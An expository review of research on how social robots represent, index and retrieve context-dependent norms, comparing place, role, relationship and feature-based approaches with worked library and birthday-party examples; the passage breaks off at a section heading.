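This account suggests that a robot should handle prohibitions differently from prescriptions and permissions. When it recognises a library, the robot would load the library's prescriptions and permissions into its active set and plan from them. It would store prohibitions by action and look one up only when its planner proposes that action. If it planned to vacuum between the shelves, it would look up vacuuming, find that the library forbids it during opening hours, and drop the plan.

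In their 2019 paper, Malle and colleagues make a similar recommendation. They expect the prescriptions for any one context to be manageable in number, and safe to pursue if the robot has activated the right ones. If the robot is about to pursue a goal that matches none of these prescriptions, it can ask for clarification, starting with something like "This goal is not among my duties".

In *What am I allowed to do here?* (2020), the humanoid robot Pepper gives its human partner a version of the recognition task. In each new scene, Pepper asks which of its own actions are obligatory, forbidden or permissible there, and stores the answers as norms for that context. Because it asks only about its own actions, it never has to learn prohibitions on things it cannot do. But it asks about all of these actions in every new scene, rather than only about one it is considering, so the method is practical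 only for a robot with few actions.

Many prohibitions concern side effects, so a robot that looks them up by action can miss them. If a robot plans to push a trolley of books, its plan doesn't include making noise, so nothing triggers a lookup of the ban on noise before the wheels start squeaking. To catch such violations in time, the robot has to predict the consequences of its plans, and this extra work offsets some of the efficiency gained by looking up prohibitions by action.

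The wording of a norm also affects when a robot of this design would retrieve it. "Be quiet" and "don't talk" are nearly the same norm, and the coders in the listing task treated such variants as equivalent. But a robot that stored the norm as a duty to be quiet would keep it active from the moment it entered, while one that stored it as a ban on talking would retrieve it only when it was about to speak. The first wording seems safer for a norm that matters the whole time the robot is in a place.

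### Doubts about the asymmetry

People took about 150 milliseconds longer to confirm local prohibitions than nonlocal ones, though the two should take equally long if people look up every prohibition only when an action comes up. Malle and colleagues say they have no ready explanation. They mention an ongoing replication with new scenes in which the two were equally slow, so the difference may have been a fluke. Repetition might also have contributed, because the researchers had to reuse some nonlocal actions across scenes, and people read a phrase faster the second time. The same effect would have worked against the result they found for prescriptions.

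The low d′ for prohibitions is open to a different objection. Many prohibitions hold in several places, so a participant who says that a ban from the boardroom list also applies in the library may be right, but the calculation counts every such answer as a failure to tell the scenes apart. Malle and colleagues argue that people had real difficulty, partly because they were less inclined to say yes to prohibitions in general, but that reluctance is compatible with the bans applying in both places. Better evidence of difficulty is that people accepted only 83% of local prohibitions, compared with 95% of local prescriptions, because bans that hold everywhere should not lower the rate for local ones.

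More worryingly, the speed advantage may have little to do with norms. A picture of a library shows books and perhaps people reading them, so "reading" is easy to recognise there whether or not anyone thinks of it as a norm. Forbidden actions seldom appear in such pictures. This would also explain why people recognised permissions as quickly as prescriptions. The follow-up with free associations answers the objection for the listing task, but the recognition task had no such comparison. If the objection is right, the robot would load what people typically do in a place, which at the beach might include eating ice cream as well as standing in line for it.

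Brain recordings give a finer measure of timing. *Genes, culture, and neural sensitivity to norm violations* (Salvador, Lam and colleagues, 2025) reports usable recordings from 197 American and 178 Japanese students, who saw a picture of a place and, two seconds later, a word for an action. Actions that violated a norm, such as singing in a hospital, produced a larger N400, a dip in the brain's electrical activity that marks something unexpected. It peaked about 430 milliseconds after the word appeared. Participants in the recognition task needed around a second and a half to confirm that an action was forbidden, so they may have noticed the mismatch much earlier and spent much of that time deciding on an answer. This is compatible with the idea that an action triggers the check, but it does not prove that people retrieve a norm so quickly, because the N400 also responds to mismatches of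 meaning that involve no norm.

### How specific norms are to a scene

Prescriptions looked highly specific to individual scenes in the listing task, but participants in the recognition task accepted 51% of those taken from other scenes. These results are compatible because the listing task measures which norms become active when people look at a scene, while the recognition task also captures norms that people consider applicable there but might not have thought of themselves. For example, people who never list "listen" for a library may readily agree that one should listen to a librarian there.

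The 51% figure probably overstates how widely prescriptions apply, because the researchers left out actions that would have been absurd elsewhere, such as checking out books in a public restroom. A yes also doesn't show how strong a prescription is. Malle's *Graded Representations of Norm Strength* reports four studies in which people consistently ranked expressions such as "frowned upon", "unacceptable" and "forbidden" from weaker to stronger. Some of the nonlocal prescriptions that people accepted may have been only mild suggestions in their new setting. Even so, a builder should not treat a scene's list as complete, because a robot that discarded every norm missing from the library list would miss many that apply in libraries.

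The choice of scenes, however, raises the share of prescriptions unique to one scene. A cave and a boardroom have almost nothing in common, so their prescriptions could hardly overlap. Malle and colleagues mention the harder case of eight different eating places, where ordering and paying would presumably appear on nearly every list. Formal and informal restaurants still have different norms, as they note, but a robot would find those differences the hardest to get right. A hospital robot moves between wards, corridors and waiting rooms all day, and nobody has shown that 87.5% of the prescriptions people list for such places would be unique to one of them.

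In a much larger survey, how specific a norm was to a situation depended on why people objected to the behaviour. *Everyday norms have become more permissive over time and vary across cultures* (2025) reports on 25,422 people in 90 societies who rated how appropriate 15 behaviours, such as laughing, arguing and eating, were in ten situations, including a library, a funeral and a job interview. Some participants also said what the main problem with a behaviour would be. The behaviour alone accounted for 91% of the variation in how often people called something vulgar, but only 40% of the variation in how often they called it inconsiderate. For example, people considered kissing in a job interview vulgar and laughing out loud in a library inconsiderate.

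This may help explain why half of the prohibitions in the listing task recurred across scenes. A ban on vulgar behaviour can apply unchanged in a restaurant and a boardroom, while a ban on noise depends on whether anyone nearby needs quiet. A robot could store general bans like the one on vulgarity once, for all public places, and attach only bans like the one on noise to particular contexts.

### Other cultures and dangerous places

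The same survey found that societies rank the 150 combinations of behaviour and situation in a broadly similar order, although some societies are more permissive than others. This is some evidence that norms depend on situations everywhere. But participants only gave ratings, without listing norms or answering under time pressure, so the survey cannot show whether prescriptions come to mind more readily than prohibitions outside the population that Malle and colleagues tested. Salvador and colleagues found an N400 response to norm violations in both their American and Japanese students, but their experiment did not compare prohibitions with prescriptions, and the difference between the two countries depended on a gene variant that only 28 of the Japanese students carried.

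Few builders will pay for a listing study in every country where they sell a robot, and some may ask a language model for the lists instead. Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling (2026), in *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms*, compared estimates from four models with the ratings from the 90 societies. On average, each model estimated the differences between societies at less than half their measured size. The models were also poor at identifying which societies were stricter about a given behaviour, with an average correlation between 0.23 and 0.33.

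The models did better on kissing and flirting than on ordinary behaviour such as talking or reading a newspaper, which a library robot would mostly need to know about. Asking in the local language helped only a little. When the question named no society, the models gave ratings close to their ratings for the United States. Eriksson and colleagues note that models estimate everyday American norms more accurately than most people do, so a model's list of norms may work well for a robot in Boston but mislead one in Riyadh. Newer models may have narrowed the gap, but a builder would have to check this against local people's answers.

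Dangerous places could reverse the asymmetry. None of the eight pictures showed an operating theatre, a building site or a chemical laboratory. Malle and colleagues suggest that high-risk scenes may bring more prohibitions to mind, and that people may agree on them more and perhaps state them more specifically. No one appears to have published a test of this conjecture. It is plausible, though, because a person who enters a room with exposed high-voltage equipment should think about not touching it before considering what to do. Until someone runs the experiment, a robot for such places should load the main prohibitions on arrival, along with the prescriptions.

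### From lists to networks

Malle and colleagues acknowledge that they have no direct evidence of how people organise the norms for a scene, apart from the modest tendency to mention widely shared norms first. Norms that people list together might be linked in memory, so that thinking of one brings up the next, or each might be linked separately to something visible in the picture. Both arrangements could produce the same lists. In *Dos and Don'ts in Social Contexts*, a conference talk on the listing task, Chi (2021) adds that prescriptions and prohibitions are organised differently, but the published abstract gives no data.

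Links between norms can't simply be copied from links between words. Almost everyone closely associates "table" with "chair", but people should eat at the table and sit on the chair. If a robot applied the norms for one object to the other, it would sit on the table.

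## How a norm network is built

A robot's norm network cannot take its links from the way people associate words, so its builder has to decide what the network should store and where the links should come from. In their 2019 paper, Malle and colleagues outline a design in which each node is a norm, with one number for how strongly people demand it and another for how many follow it. Each edge gives the probability that two norms are active in the same context. The robot also needs an index of settings, roles, activities and relationships to find the right cluster of nodes.

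### What a node holds

Malle, Rosen and colleagues (2020), in *A General Methodology for Teaching Norms to Social Robots*, write a norm as a list of five items:

N := ⟨S, C, A, D_f, P⟩

The sign := means "is defined as". S is the community, C the context, A the action, D the norm type, f the strength of the demand, and P the prevalence. A network can put the context in the index instead of the node, so a library and a hospital ward share a single node for keeping quiet.

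Strength and prevalence usually rise together. As a first approximation, the 2019 paper treats strength as a linear function of prevalence and other factors, such as how bad the consequences of a violation are. The robot still needs both numbers, because one can be high while the other is low. People sometimes keep demanding a behavior that fewer and fewer of them follow, and nearly everyone may follow a weak norm if it benefits them. A robot that tracked only prevalence would drop the first norm too early and give the second too much weight.

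The evidence for strength is fairly good, since people agree on how to rank expressions from "frowned upon" to "forbidden". Prevalence is harder to measure. The 2019 paper reports "prevalence rates" between 21% and 94% for the eight most common norms of a scene, but these are the percentages of participants who listed each norm, not of people who obey it. Hardly anyone lists the ban on undressing in the reading room, even though nearly everyone obeys it. Malle and colleagues accept that a robot cannot estimate prevalence by observation alone. They propose that the designer supply a starting value, which the robot then adjusts by watching people and asking them.

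Listing studies are only one source of nodes. For a robot that assists nurses, Malle and colleagues would also consult training materials and hospital manuals and interview the people involved. They call the result a Starting Norm Base. People would then correct it through a game in which the system proposes a sequence of actions for a given context and players comment on each proposal.

### A small library network

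The next table shows six prescriptions for a library with two roles, visitor and librarian, and two activities, reading and checking out books. The numbers are invented. Strength runs from 0.5 for something permitted to 1 for something fully prescribed.

| Norm | Strength | Prevalence | Index entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep your voice down | 0.9 | 80% | Library, any role, any activity |
| Leave used books on the trolley | 0.7 | 50% | Library, visitor, reading |
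| Wait your turn at the desk | 0.9 | 95% | Library, visitor, checking out |
| Show your library card | 1.0 | 99% | Library, visitor, checking out |
| Help visitors who ask | 0.9 | 95% | Library, librarian, any activity |
| Record the loan | 1.0 | 99% | Library, librarian, checking out |

A visitor who is reading has two active norms, about voices and the trolley. When the visitor takes a book to the desk, the trolley norm stops applying and the norms about waiting and the card start to apply. The librarian is in the same place at the same time, taking part in the same activity, but has to help the visitor and record the loan. The two people share only the norm of keeping their voices down. A robot that knew it was in a library but not whether it was there as a visitor or as staff could safely load that one norm but would have to guess which of the other five applied.

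The edges come from the same table. Suppose the four combinations of role and activity occur equally often. The norms of keeping quiet and showing a card are active together a quarter of the time. The quiet norm is active whenever the card norm is, but the card norm is active in only a quarter of the cases where the quiet norm is. "Probability of co-activation" could mean any of these figures. For retrieval, it seems better to store a separate number for each direction, because the card norm should retrieve the quiet norm more reliably than the reverse.

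The norms for showing the card and recording the loan have an edge weight of zero because no one person ever has both active, even though each covers half of the same transaction. A robot librarian waiting for a card needs the visitor's norms too, so its index has to retrieve the norms of the other person's role and mark them as expectations about that person, not as the robot's own duties.

### What the edges leave out

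With about 20 people per scene, the listing task provides too little data to estimate edges reliably by counting how often two norms appear on the same person's list. If 30% of people mention each of two norms, both would appear together on about two of the 20 lists by chance (0.3 × 0.3 × 20 = 1.8), so one or two extra joint mentions would look like a strong link.

Even perfect estimates would not capture order. In *Robby is Not a Robber (anymore)* (2019), a robot has to get a pack of batteries from a shop. Its norms require it to pick up the goods it wants and then pay at the checkout. An edge between picking up and paying would link the two actions, but a robot that left with the batteries and came back later to pay would still be consistent with that edge. The network needs a separate kind of link for order, or the norm itself has to specify it.

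Psychologists also use "norm network" in a different sense. *Beyond the single norm* (2023) examines how people's beliefs about the prevalence of different norms are connected, and whether changing one belief changes others. Such links would help a robot update its prevalence figures, but it could not use them to decide which norms to retrieve together.

### Core, periphery and small worlds

Malle and colleagues think a cluster probably has a core of strong or widely shared norms and a periphery of weaker ones. In their preliminary data, the norms people listed for a scene clustered in this way, and their 2019 paper shows such a network for library prescriptions, with larger circles for norms that more people mentioned. The only other evidence for a core is people's modest tendency to mention widely shared norms first. Both findings concern how many people think of a norm and don't show how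 norms are linked within one person's mind.

It is also unclear what would put a norm in the core. In the small library, showing the card and recording the loan are the strongest norms, but keeping your voice down is the only one linked to all the others. A robot short of time should load the best-connected norm first, since it is the least likely to be wrong. A robot choosing between two conflicting norms should compare their strength instead.

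The shape of the whole network is more speculative. Malle and colleagues expect it to be a small world, in which each node links to only a few others and the nodes form tight clusters, but a short chain of links connects any cluster to any other. Networks of word meanings have this shape. They suggest that norm networks would be even more clustered and have fewer links, because norms are specific to contexts.

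The listing data from Malle and colleagues support the clusters of a small-world network better than its short chains. The five prescriptions that recurred each linked only two of the eight scenes. Connecting eight scenes takes at least seven such links, so the listed prescriptions fall into at least three pieces with no path between them. Prohibitions may supply some of the missing links, since one recurred in five of the scenes and six recurred in three or four. But if people retrieve a prohibition only when they consider the forbidden action, these links would do little to help someone who has just walked into a room. A sample with several kinds of shop and office would no doubt contain more shared prescriptions. Until someone measures such a sample, builders have no good reason to force a norm network into a small-world shape.

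### Indexing by place or by role

The simplest index has one entry per place. Jackson, Li and colleagues (2021), in *An Integrated Approach to Context-Sensitive Moral Cognition in Robot Cognitive Architectures*, built a robot that recognises places with a laser scanner and looks up the norms that human operators have written for each. The robot's planner turns a prohibition into a constraint:

∀k, ¬(C⟨k⟩ ∧ x⟨k⟩)

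The constraint means that the context C and the forbidden action x are not both true at any step k of the plan. Because it covers every step, the robot can reject a plan that would break a norm in a room it has not yet entered. In a test scenario, the robot refused a command to violate a privacy norm in a private place.

A robot can recognise a place relatively easily, and the place stays the same while the robot is there. But if norms are indexed only by place, a visitor to a library and a librarian get the same norms. Jackson and colleagues' notation would allow a role among the conditions in C, so the limit is what the robot can recognise, not the logic.

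At the Colorado School of Mines, Ruchen Wen and Tom Williams, who also worked on that robot, developed an index based on roles. *Teacher, Teammate, Subordinate, Friend*, by Wen, Han and Williams, combines ordinary norms with the Confucian idea that a person's duties come from their role in relation to someone else. The system in Wen's dissertation, *Context-sensitive representations, reasoning, and communication for morally and socially competent robots* (2023), stores norms by role, uses them to make decisions, and can explain a decision by citing the role. A robot using this system might refuse to give a pupil the answers to a test and explain that a teacher should not do that, which is more informative than saying "that is forbidden here".

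Some of the roles in that title, such as friend and teammate, describe a relationship between two people more than a job. Reinecke, Kappes and colleagues (2025), in *The need for an empirical research program regarding human–AI relational norms*, use "relational norms" for the cooperative functions that society prescribes for each kind of relationship. An entry for a relationship must specify two people, since the librarian may be a friend of one visitor and a stranger to the next. The entry also applies wherever those two people go, so it is a poor place to store the norm of keeping quiet, which friends follow in the library but not at the beach. A robot can identify a library by the sign over its door, but relationships are harder to recognize because two friends at a table may look just like two colleagues.

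### Indexing by combinations

*NormBank* (Ziems, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues, 2023) combines all of these conditions. Its approximately 155,000 norms describe each situation by its setting, features of the environment such as the time of day, and people's roles, attributes and other behaviour. Each norm has an average of 2.6 conditions. Researchers built most earlier collections by starting from a story and asking what people should do in it. For *NormBank*, paid annotators instead received a setting and a behaviour, and described when that behaviour would be expected, okay or unexpected. For example, a customer in a café may drink coffee, but a barista on duty should not.

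This index can express exceptions that the simpler ones cannot. It is normally okay for a waiter to drink soda, and normally okay to drink soda while working, but not for a waiter to drink soda while working. A robot with separate entries for waiters and for working would wrongly conclude that a waiter may drink soda while working.

NormBank covers only a small fraction of the situations it could describe. It distinguishes 129 settings, with about 5.5 roles each, 404 environmental conditions and 578 personal attributes. Even with only one of each, there are about 166 million possible situations, and the collection covers about 70,000. Most of the missing ones don't matter, because attributes such as being blonde rarely change what someone should do. But a robot has to determine which attributes it can ignore, and the index doesn't include that information. Ziems and colleagues fill gaps by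 training language models on the collection. Their best classifier gave the right label in 75% of test cases, which used only pairs of setting and behaviour absent from its training data.

Outside evaluators judged only about half of NormBank's entries fully correct. Part of the disagreement was cultural. One annotator knew that Cambodians honour their ancestors at New Year and another did not, although all the annotators lived in the United States. A more basic problem for a norm network is that the label "expected" covers both what duty requires and what people will very probably do, so standing in line for ice cream at the beach and eating it could get the same label. NormBank also does not record how prevalent norms are or how they are linked, so a builder who started with its very detailed index would still need to make the network.

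### Indexing by who tells whom what

Even together, these indexes miss some norms unless someone adds the right conditions by hand. For example, a librarian may tell a visitor which books that visitor has borrowed, but telling the visitor's employer is a serious breach, even though the place, the librarian's role and the act of telling are the same.

Helen Nissenbaum's theory of privacy, contextual integrity, describes a flow of information by its sender, its recipient, the person the information is about, the type of information, and the condition on passing it on, such as confidentiality or consent. A flow is appropriate if it matches the norms of the context in which people shared the information. A robot that indexed its norms by these five features would look up "librarian, employer, visitor, borrowing record, no consent" and find a ban. If the recipient were the visitor, it would find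 a permission.

This approach suits a robot with cameras and a memory, which can violate privacy by answering a question. It covers only norms about information, so it leaves out others such as waiting in line or leaving books on the trolley. A library robot would therefore need both this approach and an index of places and roles, and would use the approach before telling anyone something about a person.

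### One restaurant or many

The entries in an index can be too broad or too specific. A robot with a single entry for restaurants may wait to be seated in a burger bar. If it has a separate entry for each kind of restaurant, it has to learn dozens of times that customers pay for their food, and it knows no norms for a new kind when it enters one.

A hierarchy avoids much of this trouble. The robot stores "pay for your food" once, under restaurants, and the burger bar inherits it. The burger bar's own entry holds only the norms that differ there. To find the norms for the burger bar, the robot starts with the most specific entry, then moves up a level and adds whatever does not conflict with what it already has. Inherited norms are defaults, so learning more about a place can cancel a norm as well as add one.

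Some differences between places do not require new norms. *Norms, Institutions, and Robots* (2018) separates abstract norms from the concrete surroundings in which a robot applies them. It groups the norms into an "institution", such as the one for the shop where the robot bought its batteries. Those norms refer to a buyer, goods and a place for paying, and the robot works out which object is the place for paying. A kiosk and a supermarket can therefore share one institution. A burger bar where customers pay before they get their food needs a different one, because the shop's norms put those two actions in the opposite order.

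A robot should choose its level in the hierarchy based on how strong its evidence is, and Wen shows that a system can do this automatically. A robot that had seen hundreds of people tip in restaurants, but only two people leave a sushi bar without tipping, would presumably keep the general norm until it had seen more. But a single "No tips, please" sign should settle the matter, so the strength of evidence must depend on more than the number of observations.

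### When contexts overlap

Inheritance works only when one context lies entirely inside another. A children's story hour in a library belongs to two contexts, and neither contains the other, because a library usually has no story hour in progress and bookshops hold story hours too. The norm for libraries is to be quiet, and the norm for story hours is to join in the songs. Malle and colleagues would have the robot follow the stronger norm. With a strength of 0.9 for quiet and, say, 0.7 for singing, the robot would hush the children. It needs a separate entry for the combination, as with the waiter's soda, or a rule for deciding which context takes priority.

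Olson (2025), in *A Formal Theory of Norms*, a doctoral thesis in computer science, classifies such conflicts by how the two behaviours relate. A conflict is direct if both norms concern the same behaviour, as when one requires talking and the other forbids it. It is indirect if one behaviour is a kind of the other, as when a library bans eating but allows eating fruit. It is intersecting if the behaviours only partly overlap. For example, if the library bans hot food and allows vegetarian food, the norms conflict over hot vegetable soup but not over a cold salad or a hot steak.

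Olson's calculus infers which norms a person believes in from the statements that person makes over time. When two norms conflict, it resolves the conflict where they overlap. The result can depend on the order of the statements, which makes sense for a single teacher, who may be correcting or refining an earlier instruction, but less so for strangers who happen to speak one after the other. For whole populations, Olson uses a different method that treats each statement as evidence and allows for ambiguous or unreliable speakers.

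The thesis also describes how a robot could learn norms for its network from sentences it hears. Olson's program turns a sentence such as "You should not eat in the library" into a record with a behaviour, a context and a norm type. Olson tested it on 105 sentences. Olson calls each record a "norm frame", a term Sarathy and colleagues use for a group of norms with the same context conditions and norm type, such as a library's bans on yelling and talking. An assistant called SocialBot learns privacy norms this way. When Jan asks what Karli likes, SocialBot refuses to answer because Karli believes it should not share that information. The refusal depends on the parties and the type of information, much as in Nissenbaum's theory.

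No teacher mentions everything, so any such network will have gaps. A robot that finds no entry for an action can treat it as permitted or as forbidden, and Olson implements the calculus under both assumptions. The library robot could hardly move without asking if it treated every unlisted action as forbidden, but treating them all as permitted might lead it to read a visitor's borrowing record aloud. A builder could use different defaults for different parts of the index, permitting unlisted movements and forbidding unlisted disclosures about people.

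## Recognising the context first or responding to single features

Even a robot with a complete, well-organised network of norms has to work out from its sensor data which norms apply. Malle and colleagues explored two models of this step in 2015 and restated them in a 2019 paper. In context-first selection, the agent gathers features until one context is likely, then loads the norms stored for that context. In feature-first selection, individual features, such as a chair, a stranger's phone or a person giving a speech, activate their own norms without the agent identifying the context. In the 2019 paper, Malle and colleagues do not choose between the models, because nobody knows exactly how people recognise contexts or how a context activates its norms.

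In most places the two methods give the same result. Bookshelves, reading desks and people whispering usually occur together, so a robot that responds to each of them separately selects much the same norms as one that first recognises the place as a library. Telling the methods apart requires a place where the usual cues do not occur together.

### A birthday party in a library

Suppose a staff robot pushes a trolley of returned books into a reading room. Shelves line the walls, but one table holds a cake with lit candles, balloons are tied to the chairs, and a dozen children are starting to sing. A student is reading in the far corner.

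A context-first robot combines the features it observes to judge which context it is in. Malle and colleagues prefer to base this judgement on overall likelihood, and doubt that a context is a long list of conditions that must all hold. A library with no desk in view therefore still counts as a library. In a simple version, the robot starts with a probability for each context, multiplies it by how often each observed feature occurs there, and then rescales the results to add up to 100%.

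Suppose a robot distinguishes two contexts, an ordinary library visit and a birthday party, and initially gives the library visit a 95% probability because it works in a library. The frequencies that follow are invented. Shelves are in view on 90% of library visits and at 30% of parties, a cake with candles on 1% of visits and at 80% of parties, and balloons on 2% of visits and at 60% of parties.

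| Cues seen so far | Library | Party |
|---|---|---|
| None | 95% | 5% |
| Shelves | 98% | 2% |
| Shelves and cake | 42% | 58% |
| Shelves, cake and balloons | 2% | 98% |

A robot that stops as soon as one context passes 97% loads the library norms after seeing the shelves, and hushes the children. One that waits for three cues loads the party norms, joins in the song and ignores the student. Each is 98% sure, and its arithmetic is correct, but it wrongly treats "library" and "party" as mutually exclusive when both are true. Adding a separate entry for parties in libraries would fix this, as adding one for story hours would fix that case, but someone has to write each entry in advance.

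A feature-first robot responds to each feature separately instead of adding them up to identify the context. The shelves activate the norm of keeping one's voice down. The candles activate the norm of keeping paper away from flames, which matters because the robot has a trolley full of books. The cake activates the norm that nobody cuts it before the birthday child has blown out the candles, the song activates the norm of joining in, and the student activates the norm of not disturbing people who are reading. The robot now has norms from both settings without having to identify either one.

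The robot also has one norm to keep quiet and another to sing, and it has not recognised the occasion, which might help it choose between them. Other norms may be missing because nothing in the room triggers them. The library's ban on food depends on the place, so a cake alone will not trigger it, and no object on the table shows whether the librarian agreed to the party. Malle and colleagues say that a feature-first agent relies on features occurring together in the right way. Children singing around a cake are seldom in the same room as someone studying, and a robot that depends on this pattern has trouble when the pattern fails.

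The feature-first mistake seems less serious here. A robot can detect a contradiction among its active norms and ask the librarian what to do. It has much more difficulty detecting that it never loaded half of the norms it needed, because the half it did load is consistent.

The same scene could help show which method people use. Researchers could show people a picture of a birthday cake in either a library or a living room and time how fast they recognise party norms. If people classify the scene first, they should be slower when the cake is in the library, but if the cake activates its norms directly, the room should make little difference.

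### A robot that recognises places

The place-based robot of Jackson and colleagues, a wheeled machine without arms, uses context-first selection from sensing to planning. Its laser scanner measures distances all around it and produces a three-dimensional cloud of points. Software divides the cloud into small cubes and extracts several kinds of feature from each. The software has learned beforehand which cubes and features best distinguish places. It compares the result with places the robot has visited before and outputs a label such as "corridor".

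The program that manages the robot's goals turns this label into a fact, in(corridor), and passes it to the planner as part of the starting situation, along with the goal, the norms and the robot's possible actions. A solver, a program that searches for ways to satisfy logical conditions, then looks for a sequence of actions that reaches the goal without breaking a norm. If none exists, the solver returns an unsatisfiable core, which is a minimal set of goals, norms and action requirements that cannot all be satisfied together.

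In the test, a person orders the robot to report who is in the room. To do so, the robot must first make a noise to get people's attention and then take a picture. The only norm forbids taking pictures in the washroom. The planner checks whether the robot has taken a picture rather than whether it is taking one, which causes trouble once a robot with a picture in memory changes rooms. In the corridor, the lab and the study room, the solver returned a plan to make the noise, take the picture and report. In the washroom, it returned the conflict between taking a picture and being there.

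Planning ahead mattered even in this small example. Making the noise breaks no norm, so a robot that checked only its next action would have made the noise in the washroom and then found that it could not continue. An earlier version of the software could not have handled this case, because it could not forbid an action in some places and allow it in others.

Jackson and colleagues tested only one norm, in four places in one university building. Because of the COVID-19 pandemic, they recorded the laser scans in advance and played them back, and the robot did not carry out any of the plans. It did not voice a refusal either, because they left turning the solver's output into speech for later work. People supplied the norm and the set of place labels by hand.

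The test shows that the parts fit together and that the solver applies the norm correctly once it has the right label. It gives almost no evidence of how often the robot gets the right label, and Jackson and colleagues report no error rate for this. Because the planner treats the label as certain, an error would go uncorrected. If the scanner software mistook the washroom for the study room, the solver would approve the picture.

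The scanner software also recognises particular places it has visited, rather than kinds of place. The robot can recognise this washroom, but not the one in the next building until somebody has scanned and labelled it. People can recognise kinds of place, and contexts are useful to them mainly because they can apply what they learned in one place to others of the same kind. Someone who has learned how to behave in one library knows to lower their voice in another one abroad.

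Engineers build this kind of place recognition to give the same answer even when furniture moves, lights change and people walk about. It would therefore disregard the balloons, rearranged chairs and crowd of children that distinguish the birthday party from an ordinary afternoon. The robot would correctly report that it was in the library but would not detect the party. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that they considered only location, and suggest adding other kinds of perception.

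Some later systems aim to reduce the manual work. *SONAR* (Dell'Anna and Jamshidnejad, 2024) presents an architecture meant to let robots recognise, act on and learn norms while interacting with people. *Reasoning and Planning with Dynamic Social Norms* (Olson, Salas-Damian and Forbus) guides a planner with norms that change, instead of a list that operators fix in advance.

### Norms attached to objects

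After the party, the robot has to clear the table. It should throw away the paper plates and leave the presents alone. To do this, it only needs to know what belongs to somebody, and doesn't have to decide whether the party is over or whether the room is a library again.

Tan, Brawer and Scassellati (2019), in *That's Mine! Learning Ownership Relations and Norms for Robots*, built a robot that uses norms of this kind. A typical rule forbids throwing away an object that anyone owns. For each object, the robot stores the probability that each person owns it, and it calculates the rule's value from these probabilities. If the robot knows only about Alexis and is 75% sure that a wallet belongs to Alexis, the ban on throwing the wallet away has a value of 0.75. The robot keeps the wallet if this value is above a threshold that the user has set, and otherwise puts it in the bin. The robot may take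 any action that no rule forbids.

The robot can learn a rule from direct instruction or from examples of what it may and may not do. In a simulation, Tan and colleagues told it to throw away 20 blocks, 15 of which had owners. It did not know the norms in advance and was corrected after every mistake. On average it made 6.3 mistakes, compared with 15 for a robot that assumed everything was allowed.

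Rules like these apply in a kitchen as well as in a reading room. Their weakness is that they depend on ownership, which the robot can't see. The robot estimates it from an object's position, its colour and how recently each person handled it, assuming that similar objects probably have the same owner. In the simulation, each person's blocks lay close together, and owners handled their own blocks about a hundred times as often as other people did. Under these favourable conditions, the robot predicted ownership with about 90% accuracy after learning the owners of half the blocks.

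A library would be much harder. A visitor who has been reading a book for an hour has handled it most recently, and it lies next to their coat, so the robot's cues suggest that the visitor owns it. A party causes the opposite problem, since a guest carries in a present that will belong to someone else a few minutes later. Tan and colleagues say their system cannot yet represent borrowing. A robot that knew it was in a library could correct its estimate for every book at once, so a label for the place sometimes helps even with norms about objects.

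They also demonstrated the system on Baxter, a two-armed robot. When a user stopped it from throwing away a red object and claimed the object as their own, Baxter correctly predicted that the other red objects belonged to the same person and spared them too. It then refused a second user's order to throw one of that person's objects away, but obeyed when the second user claimed to be the sole owner. The norm worked as designed in both cases, and whether Baxter threw the object away depended on whose claim it believed.

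### Norms that respond to events

In *Handling robot sociality*, Ribino, Lodato and Infantino give each norm its own trigger condition, which the robot checks against its current picture of the world. In their example, a robot goes to a post office to send a parcel for its owner. It plans to walk there, sit down if there is a free chair, wait, stand up and talk to the clerk. Its three norms are to greet people it meets, apologise after bumping into someone and give up its seat to an elderly person.

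On its way to the post office, the robot bumps into someone. This triggers the norm of apologising, so the robot adds an apology to its plan. It arrives and sits down, but when an elderly person comes in, it stands up earlier than planned and remains standing while it waits. Ribino and Lodato describe the general procedure as adding desirable actions to a plan and removing undesirable ones. The robot never has to classify the place as a post office, and it would also give up its seat on a bus.

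Ribino and colleagues ran four versions of this scenario on a simulated Nao, a small humanoid robot. They entered events such as a collision through a graphical interface, so the robot did not have to perceive them. In the simplest version, the robot talks to the clerk, but the norm of greeting people is not triggered, apparently because nobody entered the event of meeting a person. The design also treats anything missing from the robot's knowledge as false, so if the robot fails to notice an elderly person, it will behave as if there were none.

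A norm that depends on a few features can easily lack a necessary condition. For example, the norm of giving up one's seat applies when an elderly person is standing, but the programmed version requires only that an elderly person is present and the robot is sitting. A robot following this version would stand up even if the elderly person already had a seat or the room was full of empty chairs. Someone who considers the whole situation sees immediately that nobody needs the robot's seat.

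The design switches norms in groups, by value rather than by place. All three norms serve the goal of being social. If people repeatedly fail to meet the robot's expectations, for instance by not returning its greetings, it drops the goal and all three norms. A few unreturned greetings might therefore lead it to stop apologising for collisions. Ribino and Lodato's *A Norm Compliance Approach for Open and Goal-Directed Intelligent Systems* presents an approach for systems whose goals, services and norms can change.

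The same notation can be used for either method. A norm's condition can mention a place, as in the washroom rule, or an event, as in the collision rule, and one robot could have norms of both kinds. The methods differ in whether the robot settles on a description of the whole situation before it retrieves any norms.

### Letting the first norms suggest a context

Malle and colleagues also propose a way to combine the two approaches. A few conspicuous objects or people activate some norms. Because norms are specific to contexts, even a small group of active norms can make one context much more likely than the others. The robot guesses that context and looks for other features distinctive of it, which confirm or disconfirm the guess. It also uses the guess to predict other norms, and can test these predictions by watching what people do.

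At the party, the candles activate the norm of letting the child blow them out, and the song activates the norm of joining in. These norms occur together almost only at birthday parties, so the robot looks for presents and for one child everybody is turning to. If it finds them, it activates further party norms, such as congratulating the child, and watches whether the guests do so.

The method would greatly reduce how much a robot has to check. Contexts often depend on relations, such as who is doing what to whom, and in what role. Forty objects and people in view form 780 pairs, and each pair can stand in many relations, some of which take minutes to unfold. A robot testing a guess about the context can check only the few relations that matter. In 2019, Malle and colleagues considered recognising such relations out of reach for machines. AI models that describe pictures in words have since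 made it much easier, but checking every relation in view is still wasteful.

A robot should rely mainly on prescriptions to identify a context, because in the listing task they were unique to one scene much more often than prohibitions were. A ban on shouting, for example, applies in too many places to identify one. Prescriptions would probably be less reliable for distinguishing similar places, such as a ward and a waiting room.

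The combined method, as Malle and colleagues describe it, looks for the single most likely context, but a robot at the party in the library would have to accept two. This is easier if the robot starts from norms rather than from a context label, because the norm of keeping quiet is already active when the candles suggest a party. A builder would have to make sure that the robot keeps that norm once it recognises the party. Malle and colleagues did not build or test the method, so nobody knows how well it would work.

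### How a wrong first guess can confirm itself

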